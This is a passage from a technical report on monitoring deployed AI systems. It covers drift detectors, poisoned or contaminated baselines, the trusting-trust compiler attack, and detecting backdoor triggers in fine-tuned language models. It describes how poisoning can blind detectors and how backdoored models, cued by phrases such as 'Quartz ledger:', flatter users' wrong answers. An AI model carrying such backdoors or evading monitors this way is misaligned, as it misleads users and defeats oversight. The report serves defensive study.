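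for each date and raises an alarm if the largest *G* exceeds a threshold. If ten readings average zero and the next ten average 1*σ*, *G* is 5, which is unremarkable when the analyst has tried many dates. With 100 readings on each side it is 50, which is very strong evidence. A long history can't fully make up for a short recent period, since with 100 readings before the change and ten after it, *G* is only about 9.

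Checking every possible change date after each new reading takes longer as readings accumulate. The FOCuS algorithm, described in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021), saves time by discarding dates that can no longer produce the largest result. In tests on many data series at once, it performed substantially better than another method that had estimated the original averages from 500 training readings. The other method tended to do better when both had the true averages, so FOCuS's advantage seems to come from allowing for uncertainty about the starting level. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) provides software for R and Python.

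The result gives the most likely date of a change but not whether the system was normal before or after it. If someone repaired a faulty system in June, *G* will be just as large as if someone had damaged a working one.

### Adjacent and adaptive windows

Most drift detectors in machine learning compare a window of recent data with a window of older data. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats et al., 2024) describes several ways to choose the older window. A fixed window stays at the beginning of the record, while a sliding one follows just behind the recent data. Smaller windows react faster to change but give noisier results. None of the papers reviewed in the survey explained how to choose a window size that represents a stable period.

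ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, chooses the size from the data. It keeps adding new readings to a single window and tries different ways of cutting that window into an older part and a newer part. If the two averages differ by too much, it drops the older part. For readings between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the threshold is

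*ε* = √(ln(4*n*/*δ*)/(2*m*)), where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their total, and *δ* limits the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose an operator records a 1 whenever a user complains and a 0 otherwise, and sets *δ* to 0.05. With 500 requests in each part of the window, the complaint rates must differ by 15 percentage points to signal a change. With 5,000, about 5 points is enough, so the window becomes more sensitive the longer the system stays stable. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on both false alarms and missed changes.

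Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, object that a detector's result depends on where it divides the data into windows. In their example, the average of a series rises in steps from 0 to about 10. Splitting the series in half gives two averages that differ by only about 5, half the true change. They conclude that an alarm shows only that the two chosen windows look different, and that operators can rarely verify whether a real drift occurred. This objection is stronger against retraining a model automatically after an alarm than against starting an investigation.

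### A slow rise, measured against two references

Gradual drift is harder to detect than abrupt drift. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found this even for detectors that had labels. Cerqueira and colleagues tested detectors without labels, and one of these, ABCD(X), found 96% of abrupt rearrangements of the input columns but only 76% of gradual ones.

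Comparing scores with a recent average can hide a gradual change. Suppose a score has daily noise of *σ* and its underlying level rises by 0.01*σ* a day. An operator compares each day's score with the average of the previous 30 days. Those days are on average 15.5 days old, so the expected gap is 15.5 × 0.01*σ* = 0.155*σ*. The gap stays the same however long the rise continues, because the reference rises at the same rate.

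With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, a gap this small raises the daily chance of an alarm only from 0.27% to 0.30%. The operator probably wouldn't notice the difference in a year of monitoring.

Now suppose the operator compares each score with a frozen reference, the underlying level on day 0. The expected gap is 1*σ* on day 100 and 3*σ* on day 300. An alarm will probably come much earlier than day 300, because noise sometimes pushes a single day's score over the limit. The chance that this has happened at least once reaches 50% by about day 95.

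The operator can recover the trend from the 30-day comparison by adding up the daily gaps. After 100 days they total about 15.5*σ*, while noise typically contributes 4.6*σ*. The method works because most of the intermediate days cancel out, so the total largely compares the latest month with the first, which serves as an old reference.

An adaptive window also does better than a fixed 30-day one, because it keeps growing until it detects a change. After *n* days, the averages of its two halves differ by 0.005*nσ*, and the noise in that difference is 2*σ*/√*n*. The difference reaches three times the noise around day 113. ADWIN's threshold is stricter, so it would take longer.

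### When the frozen reference is worse

Comparison with a frozen reference flags every lasting change as suspicious, including expected ones. Suppose a score varies with the seasons by 2*σ* above and below its yearly average. If the operator froze the reference at the low point in January, the gap will reach 4*σ* every July. If the score is instead compared with the previous 30 days, the seasonal gap never exceeds about 0.5*σ*. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier would remove the seasonal effect, but that requires more than a year of records.

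Authorised updates cause a similar problem. If an approved update raises the score by 4*σ*, the frozen reference will produce alarms almost every day, and a later unauthorised change of 1*σ* will be hard to notice among them. The 30-day average adjusts to the update within a month, as it would to an attack.

The frozen reference also contains random error. A single day's score is typically off by 1*σ*, and that error remains in every later comparison. Averaging the first 30 days reduces it to about 0.18*σ*. An operator can use the frozen reference to detect slow changes and the recent one to detect sudden changes, but using both produces more false alarms to investigate.

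### Betting that the order matters

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, test for change without a reference period or an assumption about the shape of the distribution. They assume *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the observations would not change their joint probability. This holds for independent draws from one unchanging distribution but not for a steadily rising series, because the same numbers in random order would rarely rise steadily.

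The method begins by giving each observation a score, such as its distance from the average. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which uses the method to decide when a model needs retraining, then converts the newest score into

*p*ₙ = (number of lower scores + *θ* × number of equal scores)/*n*

where *θ* is a random number between 0 and 1, and the equal scores include the newest one itself. This is the newest score's rank, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, the values of *p*ₙ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the scores start to rise, the values cluster near 1.

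The next step is to bet on where *p*ₙ will fall. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) compares this to a game in which a player starts with a capital of 1 and never risks bankruptcy. Suppose the player multiplies the capital by 1.5 whenever *p*ₙ is above 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. If nothing has changed, both results are equally likely, so the expected capital stays at 1. If a change pushes 90% of the values above 0.5, the capital typically passes 100 after about 16 observations.

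A capital of 100 is strong evidence because of *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the game is fair, then for any *C* of at least 1,

P(the capital ever reaches *C*) ≤ 1/*C*

A player who starts a fair game with a capital of 1 and stops on reaching 100 still has an expected capital of 1. The player can therefore reach 100 at most 1% of the time, because reaching it more often would raise the expected capital above 1. *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024), which applies the method to machine learning, therefore treats a capital of 100 as significant at the 1% level.

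This 1% applies to the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts and however often the operator checks. With an ordinary test, false alarms accumulate as the operator repeats it.

The guarantee can delay detection, because a player who keeps betting against a stable system usually loses money before the change. With the simple bet above, the capital typically falls from 1 to below a millionth after 100 normal observations. The player would then need about 64 observations after the change to reach 100, instead of 16. Practical versions therefore adapt their bets to recent values, and *Betting on Moments* (2026) develops a new way to do this. A monitor can also reset the capital from time to time, but the 1% bound then no longer applies to the monitor's whole lifetime.

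Live data often violate exchangeability for harmless reasons. If complaints rise every Monday, their order carries information, and a suitable bet will eventually make money even if the weekly pattern never changes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measured the effect of order on a different group of detectors. With thresholds set on shuffled data, they raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two real data streams in their original order. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors almost unable to detect the changes that the researchers had introduced. Models that keep learning after deployment raise another difficulty, discussed in *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), because they produce the scores that the test assumes are exchangeable.

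### False alarms and delays in practice

Lukats and colleagues compared seven detectors that never use labels on 11 real data streams. They could count false alarms and measure detection delays on only one stream, because only that one had both stable periods and abrupt changes at known times. It contains 52,848 recordings of insects' wingbeats inside a trap. The recordings are arranged by temperature, which affects the wingbeats, to produce five abrupt changes. The table shows each detector's results with its best settings.

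| Detector | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings before detection | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% |
| CSDDM | 2,328 | 220 | 0% |
| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% |
| IBDD | 2,451 | 211 | 40% |
| OCDD | 3,348 | 340 | 20% |
| SPLL | 5,185 | 133 | 20% |
| UDetect | 1,446 | 248 | 20% |

D3 trains a classifier to distinguish recent data from older data and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. It had by far the best overall score on the three measures combined, even though it missed three of the five changes. BNDM tests each input feature separately and detected all five changes, so it might be the better choice for someone looking for tampering, although it would raise roughly ten false alarms over the whole stream.

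These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's best settings after seeing how it performed on this stream. An operator who doesn't know when the real changes occurred cannot do that.

The amount of data in each comparison also affects how often false alarms occur. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a dataset of adults' incomes, using a fixed reference known to be clean. The Population Stability Index, a histogram comparison common in banking, raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200. When the simulation gradually shifted people's ages by 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, took two days to detect the change. A shift of five years took about seven days to detect.

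That test raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, which seems too low. Testing 14 columns separately at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about half of all days. The software may have corrected for the number of tests automatically. That would also explain why Singh's tables show no improvement from adding a correction, although Singh claims a substantial improvement in the text.

### A fault that never changes

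All of these methods detect changes over time. If a system was faulty throughout the record and the fault stayed the same, they raise only their usual false alarms.

Suppose the retailer's model has missed 20% of refund requests since its first day. A self-starting chart includes those mistakes in its running average, ADWIN finds no difference between older and newer data, and a martingale detects no pattern in the order of the data. The result would be the same if an attacker had altered the system or its history before monitoring began.

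The retailer could find this fault by having staff check the model's answers on a random sample of emails. If they read 2,000 emails and 10% were refund requests, they would expect to find about 40 requests that the model had missed.

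## What if the baseline data already contain attacks?

Unlike a constant fault, attacks may affect only part of the record. Suppose the retailer wants to detect emails that try to manipulate its refund model, and an engineer sets the monitor's limits using 10,000 emails from last year. If fraudsters sent 1,000 of them, the limits will be partly based on the fraudsters' emails, and the monitor may then accept similar ones.

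In anomaly detection, *contamination* means the presence of abnormal or attacker-made examples in data treated as normal. Researchers have developed methods to reduce its effects without knowing which examples are bad. These methods all assume something about the abnormal examples, such as that they are rare, brief or unlike the others.

### The contamination model

The usual model treats the observed data as a mixture:

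P(observed) = (1 − *ε*) P(normal) + *ε* P(other)

Here *ε* is the share of the data that did not come from the normal process, whether it came from attacks, faults, recording errors or anything else. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) reports that studies of the problem typically test values of *ε* from 0% to 20%, and cites an analysis of 57 benchmark datasets in which the median share of anomalies was 5%. An attacker could contaminate more than 20% of the data.

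For a deployed AI system, *ε* depends on what the attacker changed and when. If someone altered the system prompt for one day of a ten-day baseline, about 10% of the recorded answers are suspect. If they altered it before the first day, every answer is suspect, leaving no normal ones to recover. A backdoor (covered in a later section) may add almost no suspect answers to the baseline, because its trigger is rare.

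Suppose the engineer gives each email a score for how unusual it is. Scores for ordinary emails follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fraudsters' emails make up 10% of the total, and their scores have the same spread around an average of 10. The average of all the scores is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and their variance is

1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 10

so the standard deviation is about 3.2. A limit three standard deviations above the average is about 10.5, and roughly 69% of the fraudsters' emails fall below it. Statisticians call this *masking*, because the anomalies inflate the very limit that should reveal them.

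The engineer could instead use the *median*, the middle score when all the scores are sorted, which is 0.14 here. The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median distance from the median, about 0.77. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives about 1.14, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. The limit is then 0.14 + 3 × 1.14, or about 3.6, and practically all of the fraudsters' emails exceed it.

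| Share of attack emails | Limit from average and standard deviation | Limit from median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 19.0 | 9.6 |

On clean data, the median needs about 57% more readings than the average to be equally precise. That is a small drawback if the engineer has thousands of emails and reason to doubt some of them.

### The breakdown point

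The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of the data someone would have to replace to move the estimate as far as they liked. For the average, it is practically zero. If 999 readings are 0 and one is a million, the average is 1,000, but the median is still 0. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) both have a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible for estimates that shift or stretch along with the data.

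An estimate can be misleading well before it breaks down. With 40% contamination, the robust limit in the table misses about a third of the attack emails. With 60%, the median moves to 9.0, among the fraudsters' scores. A monitor that flags scores too far from the median in either direction would then flag about two-thirds of the ordinary emails and almost none of the fraudulent ones.

### Which group is normal?

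No formula can identify the attacks from the scores alone, because the scores don't contain enough information. If 55% of the scores are near 0 and 45% are near 10, an analyst can see two groups but can't tell which one is legitimate. The same scores could come from a mailbox of mostly legitimate messages or one of mostly attacks. The analyst has to assume that most of the data are normal or use evidence from another source.

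A small sample known to be normal can help an analyst estimate how much of the baseline is abnormal. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010), Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied what an analyst can learn by comparing such a sample with a larger, unlabelled one. Suppose staff verify some ordinary emails and find that 50% are short, 40% medium and 10% long. In the unverified baseline, the shares are 45%, 36% and 19%. Dividing each baseline share by the verified one gives 0.9, 0.9 and 1.9. Normal emails can therefore make up at most 90% of the baseline, since any larger share would require more short and medium emails than the baseline contains.

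The true share of ordinary emails could be lower, because the figures fit both a baseline with 10% attacks, all of them long, and one with 20% attacks, half of them long and half with the same mix of lengths as ordinary emails. Blanchard, Lee and Scott show that the share of attacks can be identified if the abnormal distribution does not contain a portion of the normal one. An attacker who imitates ordinary emails violates that condition, so the analyst can find only a minimum for the share of attacks.

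If most of the data are bad, an analyst can still produce a list of candidate estimates of what normal data look like. Suppose only 30% of the emails are normal. Attackers could arrange the other 70% into two groups that look just as coherent, so the analyst couldn't confidently tell which group is normal. But at most three separate groups can each contain 30% of the data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant turned this idea into an algorithm in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). If the good data are not too spread out, the algorithm returns a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list gets longer as the share of good data falls. They also showed that a small set of verified data can be enough to choose from the list, even if it is too small to give a good estimate by itself.

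### Voting among detectors from different times

Many attacks are brief, which gives an analyst another way to separate them from normal data. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, used this to clean the training data of network intrusion detectors:

1. Divide the older records into short periods and train a separate detector on each.
2. Have every detector label each packet in a later set of records as normal or abnormal.
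3. Remove packets that more than a chosen share *V* of the detectors call abnormal.
4. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

Suppose there are 100 detectors, each trained on a different period, and *V*, the share that must flag traffic as abnormal before the analyst removes it, is 35%. If an attack occurred in 20 of the periods, the other 80 detectors should flag it, and the analyst removes it. If it occurred in 70 periods, only 30 detectors should flag it, so it stays. Lowering *V* removes attacks that occurred in more of the periods, but it also removes more unusual, legitimate traffic.

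The researchers collected 500 hours of real traffic from three servers at their university. They used 300 hours to train the detectors, mostly in three-hour periods, 100 for the final training set and 100 for testing. When the training data wasn't cleaned, a detector called Anagram found none of the known attacks, because it had learned from similar ones. After cleaning, it found all of them. The detection rate of a second detector, Payl, rose from 0% to 77% on the first server, from 40% to 61% on the second and from 64% to 87% on the third.

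Anagram's false-alarm rate was only 0.10% on the busiest server, but the test data contained about 775,000 packets and 99 known attack packets, so there would have been nearly eight false alarms for every attack packet. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending flagged packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server, which would check them automatically. They chose the value of *V* that gave the best detection, which would be hard without knowing where the attacks were.

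The method's success depends much more on how long an attack lasts than on how much data it contributes. When the researchers put one attack packet into every period and into the set to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The rate may have stayed above zero because they added only one of several kinds of attack. Anthropic's routing fault, which affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks, would have been similarly hard to remove by voting among daily records from those weeks.

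One proposed remedy is for several organisations to exchange descriptions of the traffic they have rejected. An attack that is constant at one site may be brief or absent at another, so the first site can recognise it from the second site's description. The exchange would be less useful if every site had downloaded the same compromised model, because the fault could be constant everywhere.

*A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber, 2023) uses overlapping periods differently. It scores each reading by how much its average prediction error rises when models are trained without it. An ordinary reading might have an average error of 1.0 when it is in the training data and 1.1 when it is not, for a score of 0.1, because plenty of similar readings remain. A rare anomaly's error might rise from 1.0 to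 4.0, for a score of 3.0. The analyst then removes the readings with the highest scores.

This method assumes that most readings are normal, but it doesn't require an estimate of what share are contaminated. In tests on machine sounds and simulated aircraft engines, Ulmer and colleagues report that it performed about as well as training on normal readings alone, and often better. But if the same fault is present in every period, leaving out one faulty reading makes little difference, so its score should be close to zero.

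### Latent outlier exposure

Removing suspicious examples throws away information about what anomalies look like. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that keeps these examples and trains the detector to treat them as abnormal. The analyst must first assume what share of the data is contaminated, say 10%.

The detector has two *losses*, numbers that training tries to reduce. In a simple version, the normal loss is the squared distance *d*² from a central point, and the abnormal loss is 1/*d*². Reducing the first pulls an example toward the centre, and reducing the second pushes it away. During training, the program ranks the examples by

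*d*² − 1/*d*²

and provisionally labels the highest 10% as anomalies. An example at a distance of 2 scores 3.75, while one at 0.5 scores −3.75. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the appropriate loss for each group, ranks the examples again, and repeats. Once training is finished, it uses only the normal loss to score new data, since future anomalies may look different.

Qiu and colleagues tested contamination of 5% to 20% on image data and 10% on 30 tabular datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one detector had an AUC of 0.957 when trained on clean data and 0.913 when 10% of the training images were anomalies. Latent outlier exposure raised the AUC on the contaminated data to 0.949. When the assumed share of anomalies was wrong by 5 percentage points, the AUC fell by at most 0.014.

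The results on surveillance video were less reassuring. The "soft" version of the method treats each suspected anomaly as partly normal and partly abnormal during training, while the "hard" version gives it a single label. The table shows the AUC at three levels of contamination.

| Training method | 10% | 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all frames as normal | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Repeatedly remove suspected anomalies | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.693 |
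| Latent outlier exposure, hard | 0.823 | 0.596 | 0.568 |
| Latent outlier exposure, soft | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.715 |

The hard version was worse than doing nothing at every level. If the first labels are wrong, further training on them can reinforce the mistake. An operator without labelled test data could not easily detect this, so the soft version seems safer.

### Adjusting a detector after training

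An operator who buys a finished detector may have no access to its training data. Patra and Ben Taieb's method, EPHAD, leaves the detector as it is and adds a second opinion to its scores:

new score = old score + *T*/*β*

Higher scores mean more normal. *T* is the second opinion, or evidence, and a larger *β* gives it less weight. Suppose a detector gives a contaminated example 0.6 and a normal one 0.5, while the evidence gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With *β* at 0.5, the new scores are 1.0 and 2.3, so the normal example correctly scores higher. With *β* at 10, they are 0.62 and 0.59, so the contaminated example still scores higher.

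The operator doesn't need to know what share of the data is contaminated, but does need good evidence about which examples are normal. The adjustment brings the estimated distribution closer to the normal one only if the average of *T*/*β* on normal data is greater than log E[exp(*T*/*β*)], where E is the average over the contaminated distribution. If 10% of the data are abnormal and *T*/*β* is always 1 for normal examples and 0 for the rest, the two sides are 1 and about 0.93, so the adjustment helps. If those values are reversed, the two sides are 0 and about 0.16, so the adjustment does harm. An operator can't calculate the average on normal data without knowing which examples are normal.

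Patra and Ben Taieb tested EPHAD on eight image datasets and 26 tabular datasets, mostly with 10% contamination, and also varied the share from 0% to 15%. For images, the evidence came from CLIP, an image-text model that compared each image with phrases describing normal and defective objects. Adding this evidence raised the AUC of a detector called PatchCore from 0.705 to 0.865 on one set of industrial parts and from 0.272 to 0.629 on another. The 0.272 is worse than guessing, probably because the same defective images appeared in both the training and the test data and PatchCore had stored them as examples of normal parts.

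Much of the improvement came from CLIP. Used alone, it scored 0.863 and 0.745 on the same two datasets, so on the second the operator would have done better without PatchCore. Adding CLIP to a stronger detector could make the results much worse. On a large set of industrial images, it lowered another detector's AUC from 0.891 to 0.694. A version of EPHAD that sets *β* automatically reduced some of these losses but did not remove them. The method works best when the operator has an independent source of evidence known to be good at the task, but an operator with such a source may have little need for the contaminated detector.

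### Cleaning data without knowing the share

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes Bopeto, a method that works without outside evidence or a known share of contaminated data. It uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each example and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstructions change quickly early in training, and the method is based on the assumption that those of anomalies change differently from those of normal examples.

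For ten rounds of training, the program measures how similar each example is to its reconstruction. It then calculates the standard deviation of each example's changes from one round to the next. If the similarity rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, every change is 0.1 and the standard deviation is zero. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.55 and 0.85, the standard deviation is about 0.26. A standard outlier detector finds unusual standard deviations, and the program deletes the corresponding examples.

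Masakuna and colleagues tested ten datasets, most of them from network security, finance, medicine and image recognition, at several levels of contamination. In the heart recordings, for example, the share of anomalies ranged from 7.2% to 41.2%. They report that the method kept at least 90% of the normal examples and raised the F1 scores of the detectors trained afterwards by 11.2% on average. It separated normal examples from anomalies poorly once contamination exceeded about 23%.

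It also deletes examples from clean data, because it always looks for outliers and cannot detect when there are none. The paper treats this as possibly useful, since even normal data may contain examples that interfere with training. In a deployed AI system, though, the deleted examples could be the only records of a small group of customers, and the monitor might then raise alarms whenever those customers wrote in.

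The paper's claim of a "guaranteed" clean dataset is too strong, because it assumes that anomalies behave differently in early training, and the researchers found that this didn't always hold. Some individual results are also uncertain because two tables disagree. In one, cleaning the credit card data raises the F1 score of the isolation forest detector by 0.39, and in the other it lowers the score by 0.07. Someone appears to have shifted a row by one column.

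None of these cleaning methods was tested on language model outputs. Most of the experiments contaminated the data by mixing in known anomalies, sometimes with random noise added. The results are therefore better evidence of how the methods handle careless or accidental contamination than of how they would handle an attacker who had studied the methods.

### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

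Operators often retrain their monitors to keep the baseline current as normal behaviour changes. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu and colleagues later studied how to automate this upkeep so that it wouldn't depend on a human operator. But each retraining also gives an attacker another opportunity to influence the baseline.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured this effect on a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between cities. The detector used *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the training data. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns describe normal traffic well. The detector subtracted the part of each new measurement that these patterns explained and raised an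 alarm if the remainder was too large.

An attacker who can add traffic during training can influence which patterns PCA finds. If those patterns include some of the attacker's traffic, the detector will subtract part of a later attack as though it were normal. Rubinstein and colleagues compared the detector's performance after training on clean and on poisoned data, under several strategies that differed in how much the attacker knew and how long the poisoning lasted. They found that the detector's performance approached random guessing under moderate poisoning, and that simply using more patterns did not protect it.

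PCA is vulnerable for much the same reason as the three-sigma limit in the email example. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, and extreme readings have a large effect on variance. The researchers therefore replaced it with a robust method that limits the influence of such readings. Poisoning had much less effect on this version, and its false-alarm rate on poisoned data was significantly lower than the original's. The protection still depends on most of the training data being normal.

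Before relying on a detector, an operator can also estimate how much poisoning it could withstand. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a study from Purdue University, derives the expected minimum number of poisoned examples an attacker would need to get an attack accepted as normal for three common types of detector, and checks the estimates on standard test datasets. If the number is small compared with the amount of new data that outsiders can contribute between retrainings, the operator should not let the detector retrain on that data unchecked.

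## What can stand in for a missing clean model?

Methods for cleaning a baseline fail if an attacker controlled most of it, or altered the model before the records began. The operator then has to compare the model with something from outside those records. Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago in checking a compiler without a clean copy.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so an earlier version compiles each new one. Ken Thompson explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how an attacker could exploit this.

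The attacker first edits the compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Anyone who read the source would notice this edit, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both edits whenever it compiles its own source code. After compiling this source once, the attacker deletes both edits from it. The source is now clean, but the compiler puts the edits back into every later version of itself.

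Reading the source code won't reveal the attack. Nor will comparing the compiler with the official copy, because the official copy contains it too.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a way to detect this attack with a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and the second compiler T. The investigator first checks that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S, then does the following:

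1. Compile S with T. The result, B, contains different instructions from A, because T translates code in its own way. But B should behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to produce C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, A and B are different translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. C should therefore be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, C will be clean and will differ from A.

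T can have bugs and even contain other attacks, as long as nothing in it affects how it compiles S. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and showed that it could detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source to check that it contains nothing malicious.

### Why the method works badly for neural networks

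A neural network's training data and training program are like source code, and its weights are like the compiled program. An auditor could in principle retrain the model and compare the weights, but training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, and developers rarely publish all their data.

Even with the money and data to retrain the model, the auditor would probably get different weights. Training starts from random weights and processes examples in a random order, and GPUs can round the same sum differently on different runs. Small differences grow over many training steps, so two untampered runs usually don't match bit for bit. The auditor has to compare how the models behave or how they represent text, and decide how much difference is normal.

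A model's training data, the equivalent of a program's source code, is too large for anyone to read properly. If an attacker has hidden a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, retraining on the same data will probably produce the same backdoor. Diverse double-compiling also fails to detect malicious code in the compiler's source code, but that code is short enough for people to inspect.

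The second model therefore has to be independent of the first, meaning that the suspected flaw could not have reached both by the same route. Using different files, or models from different companies, is not enough, because the two may derive from the same parent, one may have learned from the other's answers, or both may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

Suppose 5% of models carry a certain backdoor. If the suspect model and its substitute acquire it independently, both will have it 0.25% of the time. If they always inherit it from a shared parent, both will have it 5% of the time, or 20 times as often. However, the most independent substitutes also differ from the suspect in many ways unrelated to tampering, which makes a suspicious difference harder to find. Each substitute below is a compromise between independence and similarity.

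### The parent model and its other descendants

Many deployed models are fine-tuned from a public parent model. An auditor who has the deployed model's weights can subtract the parent's weights from them, which leaves only the changes made during fine-tuning. The auditor has to trust the parent and know which model it is. If the parent's identity is uncertain, provenance testing may help identify it.

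The difference between a suspect model and its parent includes everything the suspect learned in fine-tuning, and most of that is usually legitimate. A clean *sibling*, a model fine-tuned from the same parent without the backdoor, can help separate the backdoor from the legitimate changes. Roughly, if the suspect is the parent plus a task plus a backdoor, and the sibling is the parent plus the same task, subtracting the sibling from the suspect leaves the backdoor.

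*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses these comparisons to look for a trigger phrase without running the suspect model. In the experiments, small language models learned to name capital cities and to ignore users' wrong suggestions. The backdoored versions also learned to agree with those suggestions whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

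A model that watches for a particular word should have changed the weights that process that word early in the network. For each token *k*, the method calculates

σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

where Δ*W* is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's in one matrix, and *x*(*k*) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that matrix. The auditor obtains *x*(*k*) by running the trusted parent. A large result means that fine-tuning greatly changed how that part of the model responds to the token.

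These raw scores are misleading by themselves because some tokens score high in every descendant of the same parent. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares several clean siblings with one another to find each token's average score and standard deviation, then calculates how many standard deviations the suspect's score is above that average.

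Suppose one token has a raw score of 5.0, and its scores among clean siblings average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another token has a raw score of 2.0, and its scores among the siblings average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token is 0.4 standard deviations above its sibling average and the second is 5 above, so the second is the better candidate.

Khilar's method needed only five clean siblings and one more clean model as the reference, and these did not need to have learned the same task as the suspect. When Khilar applied the finished method to new triggers without further changes, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoored models of two types. In an earlier test on three models, the standardised scores identified the trigger in all three, while the raw scores identified it in none.

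The siblings also set the baseline for what is normal, so a clean model that was trained differently can trigger a false alarm. In one experiment, two of six clean models exceeded the detection threshold because their learning rate had been a quarter of the siblings'. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model.

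### What a weaker reference costs

The raw comparison is less precise when an auditor has the parent but no clean sibling. Khilar measured this on three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", which the tokenizer splits into "Zen", "ith", "protocol" and a colon. The table gives each piece's rank among 49,152 tokens in the three models.

| Token | Compared with a clean fine-tuned model | Compared with the parent alone |
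|---|---|---|
| Zen | 12, 37, 24 | 20, 168, 250 |
| ith | 5, 7, 10 | 5, 13, 19 |
| protocol | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 5 |

The loss was severe for "Zen" and small for "protocol". An auditor checking the top five tokens would have found "protocol" with either reference, but an auditor checking only the top token would have found it in two models using the clean sibling and in one using the parent.

The better reference also helped with repairs. In 17 backdoored models, Khilar edited the early layers to stop them responding to the top-ranked token. This removed the backdoor without noticeable damage in 14 models when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, and in 11 when it was the parent.

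These figures come from one researcher's preprint, which used an artificial task and mostly models with fewer than 500 million parameters. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, comparing it with its parent alone ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th, and nobody has tested the standardised method at that size. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train an equally effective backdoor to evade it.

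### Making a comparison model from the suspect

An auditor may not have a parent or sibling that closely resembles the suspect. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a comparison model by training another public model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. They call the public model the *anchor*. The procedure has four steps:

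1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations on them.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a separate, larger set of prompts.
4. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

The method relies on the trigger being rare. If the ordinary prompts don't include it, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that contain or resemble the trigger. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly, since similar prompts may suggest what it is.

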